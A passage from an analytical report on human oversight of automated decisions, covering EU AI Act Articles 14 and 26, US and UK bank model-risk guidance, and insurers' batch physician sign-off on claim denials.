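Some of these features are also harder to build properly than they look. Punzi and colleagues, working with a bank's software developers and compliance staff, examined the case in which the provider builds its product on another company's language model. The provider may be unable to get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance, and the error rates in a manual are useful only if someone was able to measure them. The employer then struggles to oversee a system whose weaknesses even the provider can't fully describe.

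### What the deployer must supply

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. An employer must tell applicants when it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

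These duties cover problems that a well-designed interface can't solve. Under Article 26, a regulator could argue that the Polish job-centre advisers whose managers discouraged overrides lacked real authority, or at least support. The article doesn't mention time, although "necessary support" could reasonably include enough time to read a file.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use, including any oversight measures they contain, but the Act otherwise leaves it free to organise its own staff. The provider therefore sets much of the standard its customers have to meet. If the instructions for the CV system require a recruiter to read every doubtful refusal, the retailer breaks the law if its recruiters skip them. If the instructions only require a trained employee to monitor the dashboard, an hour a day may be enough.

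A vendor who writes the stricter instructions makes its product more expensive to use. In this example, the retailer's labour costs rise from 800 euros to 10,000. Article 14 therefore gives rival vendors a reason to require as little human work as they think a regulator will accept. A regulator can act against a provider whose instructions are too weak, but only if it can say what adequate instructions would have contained.

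Providers and deployers who breach these duties risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is somewhat below the GDPR's maximum. If the bank had a one-in-twenty chance of being caught, a fine of about 13 million euros would be enough to make a real review of every file worthwhile, and the maximum is above that. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, and a 2026 amendment extended this to somewhat larger firms. A recruitment software company with a turnover of 20 million euros could be fined at most 600,000 euros.

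### Two people for every match

Remote biometric identification is the exception where a system must wait. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The term means identifying someone without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data, such as a face on camera, with a database. It doesn't include checking a claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it.

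This rule applies to every match, so flagging doubtful matches brings little benefit. Matches are usually few compared with the faces scanned, though, and a wrong one can lead to an arrest or an ejection from a shop. Two real reviews of ten minutes each would cost 13.33 euros at the earlier wage, but the paragraph sets no minimum time, and two ten-second clicks would cost 22 cents.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on the two people verifying the match "separately". If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches (an invented figure) and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and repeats it, the figure stays at 20%. When both look at the same blurred photograph and the same confidence score, the figure will probably be somewhere in between, since whatever misleads one may well mislead the other.

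The double check isn't required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a wrong match can do the most harm in these fields. Article 26 partly compensates by barring police who search recorded footage from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. Here too, it is difficult to tell whether someone reviewed the output properly or just clicked to approve it.

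### Position and capacity

Baum and Laux use the term "constitutive involvement" for a human in the loop, which covers both the double check and the bank clerk. The recruiter with the pause button is on the loop and has a corrective role, because the refusals go out by default. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between a system that needs approval and one that allows a limited time for a veto, whereas an older ten-step scale of automation placed the two on adjacent steps.

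Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may protect people better than the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, because a capable person on the loop can protect them better than a perfunctory one in the loop. Article 22's wording depends only on whether a person took part in the decision. Article 14 requires the overseer to be effective, which calls for preparation and a real ability to intervene. A trained recruiter who can see why the system rejected someone, has the authority to reverse the decision and knows when scores go wrong may prevent more harm than a clerk who approves all 9,500 letters.

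The argument compares a good version of one arrangement with a bad version of the other, as the terms "well-implemented" and "merely formal" show. Data protection authorities and courts have since made the GDPR's test more demanding than its wording, so the two laws differ less than they appear to from the texts alone. The distinction is still useful for deciding what an inspector should look for. Under Article 14, proving that a person was present is not enough. The inspector can test whether the recruiter is able to explain a score, find a wrongly refused applicant and stop the batch before it goes out.

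It also matters when the recruiter can intervene. Baum and Laux separate three cases:

- A recruiter who checks refusals during the 48 hours can still change the result for a particular applicant.
- One who studies last month's refusals can only improve the system for future applicants.
- One who sets limits in advance, for instance that the system may never refuse someone because of a gap in employment, shapes all later decisions without seeing any of them.

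They suggest that limits set in advance may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow. Article 14 seems to require more, since overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. However, "reverse" leaves room for correction afterwards, which helps an applicant while the job is still open but helps little once the retailer has filled it.

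People who use a system for a long time can become less able to oversee it. Baum and Laux describe a doctor who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and gradually learns from it which patterns to see as dangerous. Similarly, a recruiter who has read rankings for a year may come to judge applicants by the features the ranking favours, and then find that the ranking is usually right. Keeping a critical distance is harder still if the recruiter also chooses from the shortlist every day. Baum and Laux recommend adding a second, independent layer of people who look at overall patterns, which Article 14 doesn't require.

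Article 14's weak point is that it does not specify how effective oversight must be. Baum and Laux expect an overseer to reduce the risks "substantially", but admit that it is hard to say how much reduction is enough, because nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough" and the result depends on the system, the individual and the workplace together. The Act does not set a minimum time per case, a share of planted errors that overseers must catch, or an acceptable range for the override rate. A provider can therefore defend nearly any arrangement that looks serious, and an authority that wants to reject one has to develop its own measure while assessing the case.

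### Who escapes

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product such as a medical device or lift, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to check that product. The other high-risk systems appear in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The system used by the electrician's bank is on the list because it assesses a person's creditworthiness. If she had applied through a limited company, a system that looked only at the company's accounts would not have been on the list.

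Classification depends on what the provider intends the system for. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't change that purpose, so a provider can't escape the high-risk rules by adding a person who approves the output. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this one of the draft's most significant clarifications. It removes the motive for nominal sign-off that a literal reading of Article 22 supplies. It also means that systems designed to escalate doubtful cases to a person don't face lighter requirements. The CV system that rejects 9,500 people without human review and the one that refers the doubtful 1,500 to a person are in the same category and require the same paperwork.

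The Act exempts some systems with a smaller role from the high-risk category. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system on the Annex III list is exempt only if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier patterns of human decisions, or perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

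The fourth condition is the most attractive to a vendor. If its product only does preparatory work for a human decision, the vendor avoids Article 14 and all the other high-risk requirements. The vendor makes this judgement itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database, without needing prior approval from any authority. It therefore has a good reason to describe a ranking as a sorting aid and to stress in its brochure that people remain in charge.

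The Commission's draft defines preparatory tasks narrowly. They include indexing and searching documents, and giving a benefits officer references to the relevant legal provisions. A recommendation on a specific case doesn't count as preparatory, because it plays a decisive role in the decision. Software that converts CVs to one format or sorts degrees into standard categories can qualify, but not software that produces suitability scores. In one of the draft's examples, a background-check tool labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. The tool is high-risk even though human review is formally part of the process, because the labels heavily influence who advances.

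A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Scoring job applicants or borrowers counts as profiling, so ordinary CV rankers and credit scorers can't use it, whatever their vendors call them. Vendors will be more tempted to claim the exemption for tools that summarise files or pick out "relevant" passages for an official. Yet if a summary of an electrician's file omits that a customer paid late, that omission can decide the case as surely as a low score.

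A 2026 amendment will also make doubtful claims to exemption harder for authorities to spot, because it shortened the database entry for exempted systems and dropped the provider's summary of its reasons. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but they now have less information for deciding which providers to ask.

The exemption does encourage some human decision-making. If a vendor removes the recommendation from its product and leaves only the search function, the benefits officer must make the whole assessment, which is a real change but means more work for the office. An escalation-preferring system, which decides clear cases and passes the rest to a person, can't qualify for the exemption, however well it selects the cases to pass on.

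### General-purpose agents

An AI agent that can fill in forms, read email and rank CVs has no single purpose, so a test based on intended purpose is hard to apply to it. Under the general part of the draft guidelines, the intended purpose depends on everything the provider says about the product. If the manual, contracts and advertising present a system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent shortlisting applicants.

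This reading is broad because the Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, and the draft counts a use as specified if the provider fails to exclude it. Freshfields writes cautiously that the purpose of such systems "may potentially" include high-risk uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the point. If the reading holds, it will apply to many companies that don't regard themselves as makers of hiring or credit software. In *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*, the law firm Hogan Lovells expects the high-risk rules to affect far more organisations than the Act's bans or its rules for general-purpose models.

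A provider can't avoid the rules by splitting the work among several agents. If one agent reads the CVs, another compares them and a third writes the refusals, they count as a single system under the draft when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Even a component that performs only a narrow procedural task loses the exemption if it is part of such a system.

Providers of general agents will probably respond by excluding high-risk uses clearly and everywhere. An employer that still uses the agent to screen CVs changes its intended purpose and may legally become its provider. The employer would then have to meet Article 14 for a product it didn't build. The original provider would normally have to supply documentation and technical access, but not if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would face the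 lack of information that Punzi and colleagues describe, and would be less able than a specialist software company to fix it.

Most of what agents do falls outside Annex III, which lists high-risk systems by the area of life they affect, regardless of how autonomous they are. An agent that pays suppliers, deletes files or rewrites a company's software can do serious damage without assessing a job applicant or a borrower. Article 14 therefore applies to a simple tool that scores exam papers for a teacher but not to a fully autonomous purchasing agent.

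For covered agents, the most useful part of Article 14 could be its requirement to halt "in a safe state". An agent interrupted after sending half of the refusals is not clearly in a safe state. A regulator could use this requirement to demand a pause before any irreversible action, which would protect designs that favor escalation. The draft guidelines don't go this far, since they address only which systems are high-risk.

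### Dates and the missing standard

The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Machinery, as with cars and aircraft, will get its own version of the requirements under separate legislation.

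The Regulation attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The Commission's guidance was also late. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the late guidance played a key role in speeding the Omnibus through. It also reports that more than 110 EU businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, but the delay for Annex III was 16 months.

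Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, and their deployers, are exempt until the system's design changes significantly. A vendor that sells its first CV screener in November 2027 may keep selling the same model for years without complying with Article 14. If the vendor later makes the system pause and refer doubtful applicants to a person, an authority might regard that as a significant change, and all the high-risk duties would then apply at once. This gives vendors a reason not to add human oversight to autonomous products sold before the deadline. The exemption may not last long for products whose underlying model changes every few months, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

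The standard on human oversight could supply much of the detail that Article 14 leaves out. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting it as part of prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The standards for high-risk systems were still delayed when Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus in July 2026. The Commission must also issue guidelines on the requirements themselves, including Article 14, but had not done so when it published the classification draft in May.

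The content of the standard will matter more than usual, because most Annex III providers assess their own compliance. Only biometric systems may need assessment by an outside body. The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a new list of technologies for which such bodies can seek approval, but a CV-screening agent does not need an outside assessment. If the standard requires a documented override function and a training plan, the vendor of the silent CV system can meet both requirements. A much harder requirement would be to test whether typical users catch a set share of wrong refusals in the time they will have. The design that holds back 1,500 doubtful cases should do better on such a test if it picks the right ones.

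There is no evidence yet of how anyone complies with Article 14, because nobody has had to. No authority has fined a provider for a system that people couldn't oversee, and no court has interpreted the word "effectively". The available evidence is about how companies are preparing, and it isn't encouraging. IAPP reports that when companies need to document that they have assigned oversight to competent people under Article 26, their teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

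## Model-risk rules in banking

Bank supervisors have dealt with automated decisions for longer than most regulators, and they have rarely asked banks to involve a person in each decision. Their concern is model risk, the chance that a bank loses money or harms its customers because a model is wrong or because staff use it for an unsuitable purpose. A model in this sense is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the probability that a borrower will default on a car loan.

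In the United States, the main text on model risk for fifteen years was guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. It is known as SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. Under it, a bank could let a system refuse an applicant without anyone seeing her file, provided that qualified people had examined the system beforehand and kept monitoring its results.

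### People around the model

The 2011 guidance gave people duties at several stages of a model's life. Developers had to document what the model was for, what data they had used and where it was likely to fail. Validators then checked whether the model's theory made sense, compared its predictions with what later happened, and looked at whether it still worked as conditions changed. They were meant to be independent of the developers and of the business unit that wanted the model. The bank kept an inventory of all its models with their permitted uses, and reviewed each one at least once a year. Internal auditors checked that everyone had carried out these duties.

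The principle behind these arrangements was "effective challenge", which the guidance defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed. It depended on validators' incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the model's launch has the wrong incentives, and one who can't follow the mathematics lacks competence. Influence means senior managers act on a validator's objections even when this delays a product.

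A clerk who signs off on loan refusals lacks most of these conditions. They are easier to meet for a few validators than for everyone who approves loans, because a bank can give a few people several weeks and a direct line to the board. If two validators spend six weeks on a model at twice the hourly rate of the earlier loan reviewer, the work costs about 38,000 euros. Over 100,000 decisions, that is 0.38 euros per decision, compared with 0.11 for the clerk's click and 6.67 for a real review.

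Banks can still validate a model in name only. In January 2012, nine months after the 2011 guidance took effect, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had exceeded a risk limit and wanted a new risk model. According to the bank's investigation, published a year later, the model reviewers approved it after limited testing and may have hurried because of pressure from the unit. Staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets, one of which divided by a sum instead of an average. The new model roughly halved the reported risk, and the unit went on to lose about $6 billion. American and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million in 2013.

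### One credit model

Suppose, with invented figures, that an American bank builds a model to decide car loans and gives it to a validator with the developers' documentation. Of the bank's 100,000 applicants a year, 2,000 are self-employed people whose tax returns don't match their deposits. The model predicts that 12% of this group would default, so it refuses nearly all of them. The validator finds that the training data included only a few dozen such borrowers, too few to support the prediction.

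The validator can reject the model, approve it, or approve it with limits on its use. Rejecting it would delay the whole product because of 2% of the applicants. The validator therefore proposes approving it with the limit that it may not refuse anyone because of a mismatch and must pass these files to a loan officer. At ten minutes a file and the earlier rates, this would cost about 13,000 euros a year.

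The limit turns an autonomous design into one that escalates some loans to a person. The validator found where the model was weak and required human review there, so no law had to specify when a person must look at a loan. This is closer to escalation by uncertainty than anything in Article 22 of the GDPR or Article 14 of the AI Act. It also depends entirely on the validator. A less careful one could have approved the model without the limit, and the same guidance would then have covered a fully autonomous system.

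Next, a committee of senior managers decides whether the model can go live. The head of lending may object to the limit because a rival's product answers everyone within a minute, so the validator needs enough influence to defend it. If the committee accepts the limit, the bank records it in the inventory and the developers build it into the software. If the committee waives it, the validator can take the matter to the auditors or the board.

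Loan officers then review the 2,000 files in the first year and grant 1,200 loans. A year later, 60 of those borrowers (5%) have defaulted, compared with the 144 the model had predicted. The comparison is imperfect because the officers picked the applicants they trusted most, but it is much better evidence than the bank had before. An autonomous system that refused all 2,000 applicants would have produced no such evidence. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so if a model wrongly refuses a whole group, the bank never gets the data that would reveal the mistake.

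The 2011 guidance called for banks to analyse such overrides, and it treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model might need rebuilding. A model validator therefore sees a high override rate as evidence of a problem with the model, even though the same rate helps the bank to prove under the GDPR that its reviewers have real influence.

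At revalidation, the developers retrain the model with the new loans, and the validator tests it again. The validator might now narrow the limit to the 500 largest mismatches, or withdraw approval if the model has become worse elsewhere. A change in the economy or a new version from a vendor can bring the review forward. Escalation therefore shrinks as the evidence improves. This is good for the bank, but a vendor whose software favors escalation can't count on a permanent advantage.

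People can block this model at validation, in the committee, during monitoring or at revalidation, and any such block affects thousands of applicants. But only the loan officer could discover that one electrician's largest customer had paid late, and the officer sees her file because of the limit.

A bank that buys credit scores from a vendor, as the lenders in *SCHUFA* did, is supposed to validate them too. Because the vendor is unlikely to share its formula, the bank may have to use the vendor's test results and its own repayment records.

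### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *SR 26-2* (2026), attributes the change to fifteen years of supervisory experience and to advances in modelling. The agencies kept the main elements, including validation, monitoring, governance and checks on vendors' products, but now emphasise fitting them to each bank's size and risks.

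The accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), narrows the scope. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with many complicated models may also need it. A model must now be a "complex" quantitative method, so simple arithmetic and fixed rules without a statistical, economic or financial theory behind them don't count. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

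The car-loan model remains covered. RiskTemplate (2026), a seller of compliance templates, lists credit-scoring models as "firmly in scope", whether they use a traditional regression or a neural network. It expects some banks to shrink their inventories, but advises them to wait until examiners show how they interpret "complexity".

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies regard them as novel and rapidly evolving. Banks should still use their own risk management and governance to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out, according to a footnote quoted in Cutover's *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI*. Cutover sells software to banks and benefits if they see more work to do, but the footnote supports its point that agents are not unregulated.

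The exclusion matters most where an agent uses an ordinary model. For example, an AI agent might collect the electrician's documents, send the figures to the credit model and decide whether the result is doubtful enough to call a loan officer. The April guidance covers the credit model but not the agent, so a validator could carefully validate the score while nobody tests the agent's decision not to call the officer. A careful bank would test both, but it would be testing the agent on its own initiative.

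The bulletin also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", which usually means a written finding that a bank must fix something by a certain date. The formal change is smaller than it sounds, since guidance was never binding law and the agencies had adopted rules in 2021 against criticising banks merely for departing from it. Examiners can still act when a bank's practice is unsafe or breaks a law, but they lose some of their authority to insist on validation before anything has gone wrong. A bank's own validators also have a weaker argument when they warn the head of lending that examiners will criticise the bank.

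The agencies also promised to issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Greenfield (2022), an OCC official, said in congressional testimony on bank AI that they had asked for views once before, in 2021. News accounts of the OCC's next step, in November, do not mention a new request, which is weak evidence that the agencies had not yet issued one.

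### The OCC's examiner framework

On 4 November the OCC filled part of the gap on its own with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Despite its title, the framework deals with the AI that banks use now. A recent executive order introduced the term "super intelligence" for what American law had called artificial intelligence, including its expected future capabilities.

The framework covers AI in lending, payments, fraud detection and other everyday banking. The OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and leaves other models to the April guidance. The bank's loan systems therefore fall under different documents depending on the type of model they use.

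| System at the bank | April guidance | November framework |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical credit model | Covered | Mostly left to the April guidance |
| Fixed rule that refuses every mismatch | Not a model, so not covered | Relevant if the rule runs an agent that acts |
| Language model that drafts a memo for the loan officer | Excluded | Covered, probably as lower risk |
| Agent that reads the file and sends the decision | Excluded | Covered, probably as higher risk |

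The last column reflects the framework's main idea of matching controls to what could go wrong. The framework suggests that a bank may sort its uses of AI into risk tiers by their potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much the bank lets the system do by itself. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. Uses with greater consequences may call for tighter limits on autonomy and more direct human oversight.

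The OCC's tiered approach is better than putting all AI in a single category. The Systemic Risk Centre in London (2025) warns against classifying risks too broadly, citing how investors and regulators once treated all AAA-rated debt as equally safe, whether it was a company bond or a complicated bundle of mortgages. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act has a related weakness because it leaves out the autonomous purchasing agent, which the OCC's approach would put in the higher tier.

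The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes how the framework defines human oversight. Human in the loop means that a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. Human on the loop means active monitoring by someone with the "authority and practical ability to intervene". How much involvement is appropriate depends on factors such as consequences, reversibility and the volume of cases.

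The second definition is stricter than the first. A recruiter with a pause button but under eight seconds for each refusal would have trouble showing a practical ability to intervene. The clerk who approves loan refusals in ten seconds can at least argue that a review and an approval took place, since the definition of human in the loop mentions neither authority nor ability. But the technology company IBM, in its white paper for banks *Beyond the black box* (2026), interprets regulators as expecting such controls to be "meaningful, not ceremonial". An examiner could reasonably read the word "review" the same way.

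The tiers also give a bank a reason to add the clerk, if more human oversight can put a system in a lower tier with lighter controls. On paper, a clerk who approves all 100,000 decisions provides more oversight than an officer who reads the doubtful 15,000. The European Commission's draft guidelines avoid this problem because human involvement doesn't change whether a system is high-risk. The OCC could avoid it too if its examiners first classified a system by what would happen without the person, then considered how much the person helps.

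Escalation fits naturally elsewhere in the framework. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may write down, before deploying an agent, what the agent can do, which data it can use and which circumstances may require human review or suspension. A bank could include the mismatch among those circumstances. An examiner could then sample files with mismatches and count how many reached an officer, which is much easier than judging whether oversight was "effective".

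The framework is optional and sets no enforceable standards. Its verbs are "may" and "could", and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. The document is also a small example of the problem it deals with. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI and states in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. That may well be true, but a bank could make the same statement about a review that took a clerk ten seconds.

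### What examiners and their critics want

Although guidance of this kind is unenforceable, banks typically comply with it closely, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026). They have good reason to, because they deal with the same examiners year after year, and a poor rating can hold up a merger or a new branch.

By June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a standing topic in their routine examinations, according to Quartz (2026), which cites Reuters. Examiners asked what technical limits a bank places on its AI systems, how it organises human review and whether it can shut a system down in an emergency. At that point they were collecting facts and hadn't prescribed any practices. By October the questions had moved towards agents. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers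 and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that American regulators were asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems and whether they used agents in cyber defence.

Bank examiners are much better placed to find a nominal sign-off than a data protection authority that waits for complaints. They can demand the logs, interview the clerk and return the next year, and at the largest banks they work on the premises. In the earlier calculation, with a one-in-twenty chance of detection, it took a fine of about 1.8 million euros to make real review of the doubtful files worthwhile. If detection were certain, 89,000 euros would be enough. American bank supervision therefore provides the detection that the GDPR lacks, but it has given up much of the penalty. Examination findings are also confidential, so a vendor can't show customers that examiners preferred its design.

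Federal supervisors largely agree on the direction. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in July for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). This is compatible with strict treatment of agents that move money, but doesn't guarantee it. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that new rules may be unnecessary because examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely (Harker, 2026, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*).

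The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. She is concerned about AI-enabled risk in general, but those policies also determine what an examiner can do about a clerk who approves everything. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

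In September, without waiting for Congress, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners can use when they inspect a bank's AI. States supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Most of these banks are far below $30 billion, so the states reach many lenders for whom the April guidance has little relevance. Using the material is optional for state examiners, as using the OCC's is for federal examiners.

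*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in the trade publication American Banker, proposes a harder test than most of these documents. To pass, a bank must be able to name, without making a phone call, the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes, and naming a committee would not count.

### The British rules

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects a named senior manager to take overall responsibility for how a bank manages its models. The PRA set out this expectation in SS1/23, its supervisory statement on model risk, which took effect in May 2024. Under British law, regulators can take action personally against senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps in their area of responsibility. The PRA's expectation covers one manager for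 the whole framework rather than one for each AI agent, but a manager who faces that personal risk is more likely to support a validator who objects to a model.

*Agent Risk Management*, by the blogger quintona, lists the five principles in the PRA's statement: identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to mitigate risk. These measures include restrictions on a model's use, like the one on mismatches. The PRA considers these expectations relevant to AI in modelling, and its statement, unlike the American guidance, does not exclude generative or agentic systems. An agent whose output meets the statement's definition of a model therefore belongs in the inventory and needs validation.

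The PRA's statement applies only to banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital, which leaves out many smaller lenders. It is an expectation and not a statute, although the PRA may still criticise banks that ignore it.

Wider coverage doesn't make validation work on agents, either. Participants at Bank of England roundtables with regulated firms considered that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents multiply, and that agents also challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that they urged supervisors to shift towards testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Firms have an interest in this conclusion because they would have to pay for validation, but the practical difficulty is real. The two validators in the example need six weeks to review one credit model. At that rate, a bank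 with 300 agents, each updated monthly, would need 3,600 reviews a year and more than 800 full-time validators.

Supervisors could rely on automated tests for routine updates and require a full review only when an agent gains new powers, such as permission to send refusals. If the bank needed 20 full reviews a year, five validators could handle them. Automated testing is easier for a system that must stop at a fixed boundary, because the test only has to check whether it stops.

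### Selective review without a penalty

None of these banking rules requires a person to sign each loan decision, so they create much less need for the clerk than a literal reading of the GDPR does. The OCC's tiers are the main exception. An American bank that doesn't want loan officers can run an autonomous system. Its choice between that and an escalation-preferring system depends largely on how valuable the officers' corrections are.

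Selective review can pay for itself even when no rule requires it. In the earlier example, officers read 15,000 doubtful files for 100,000 euros a year and reverse the system in 20% of them, which makes 3,000 reversals at about 33 euros each. If 60% of those reversals are improvements and 40% make things worse by a similar amount, the net gain is 600 better decisions at about 167 euros each. A five-year car loan of 15,000 euros, with an annual margin of 2% on an average balance of 7,500 euros, earns the bank 750 euros, and a default can cost it thousands.

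Reading the other 85,000 files costs another 567,000 euros. At a reversal rate of 1%, this produces 850 more reversals at 667 euros each, before allowing for mistakes. Hardly any lender would pay for that voluntarily. Supervisors who match oversight to risk ask for about as much review as a prudent lender would choose, which helps explain why banks follow guidance that nobody enforces. The guidance can still help a vendor that prefers escalation by making a bank look for weaknesses it would otherwise have missed, as the validator did with the self-employed applicants.

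The incentive is different when the bank profits from the error. Suppose an AI agent handles requests for refunds of a 30-euro account fee and wrongly refuses some of them. Each wrong refusal earns the bank 30 euros, unless the customer complains or leaves, and each real review would cost it another 6.67 euros. If the agent passed doubtful requests to an employee, the bank would lose money on every correction. Because any single mistake has small consequences, the bank could place the agent in a low tier with light oversight. An examiner who noticed the pattern could object under consumer protection law, but the model-risk guidance would give the bank no reason to buy a system that refers doubtful requests to employees.

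## Doctors' sign-off on health insurance denials in the United States

A health insurer can profit from wrongly denying a claim. If it refuses to pay for a blood test, the patient or the laboratory bears the cost, and the insurer or its client keeps the money. Many American states therefore let only a doctor or another qualified clinician deny a claim on medical grounds, but allow insurers to approve claims by machine.

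### How a claim reaches a doctor

Care is medically necessary if it suits the patient's condition under accepted clinical standards. An insurer can check this before treatment (prior authorization), during a stay in a hospital or nursing facility, or afterwards, when the bill arrives. It can also deny a claim for administrative reasons, such as a lapsed policy, and these denials usually don't require a clinician's sign-off.

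Former insurance executives told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, that staff ordinarily enter a claim into the insurer's system, a nurse screens it, and a medical director reviews it. Medical directors are doctors employed by the insurer, and regulators expect them to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy before they decide.

Lawmakers want a licensed person to be responsible for a denial because it overrules a doctor who has examined the patient and can leave her untreated or in debt. An automatic approval gives the patient what her own doctor asked for. If it is a mistake, the payer loses money, but payers can usually protect themselves.

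Wrong approvals can also do harm. Unnecessary treatment can injure patients, and it can cost employers money, because many large employers pay their workers' claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. Emerson (2026) reports in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* that six such employers are suing UnitedHealth over allegedly improper approvals and undisclosed fees.

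Processing a denial properly can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so insurers often spent less by paying for cheap tests than by refusing them. The requirement to involve a doctor therefore protected some patients whose files no doctor ever saw.

### Cigna's batches

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, removed most of the cost of having doctors review claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The system uses a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each one necessary. If the codes on a bill match the list, the software approves payment. If they don't, it sends the claim to a medical director, who signs denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

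In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published figures from Cigna's internal records showing that its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours, enough to occupy roughly 150 doctors full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February.

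In 2014, according to its planning documents, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain test of nerve damage without review. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If each denial had cost a few hundred dollars to process, Cigna would have lost money on the change. Quick batch signatures made the change profitable, and Cigna added the test.

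Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. The share can be far lower across the industry. Rogin, reporting for PBS, cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of 49 million denials in 2021. One Cigna patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, appealed after receiving a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although only a test could have documented one. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

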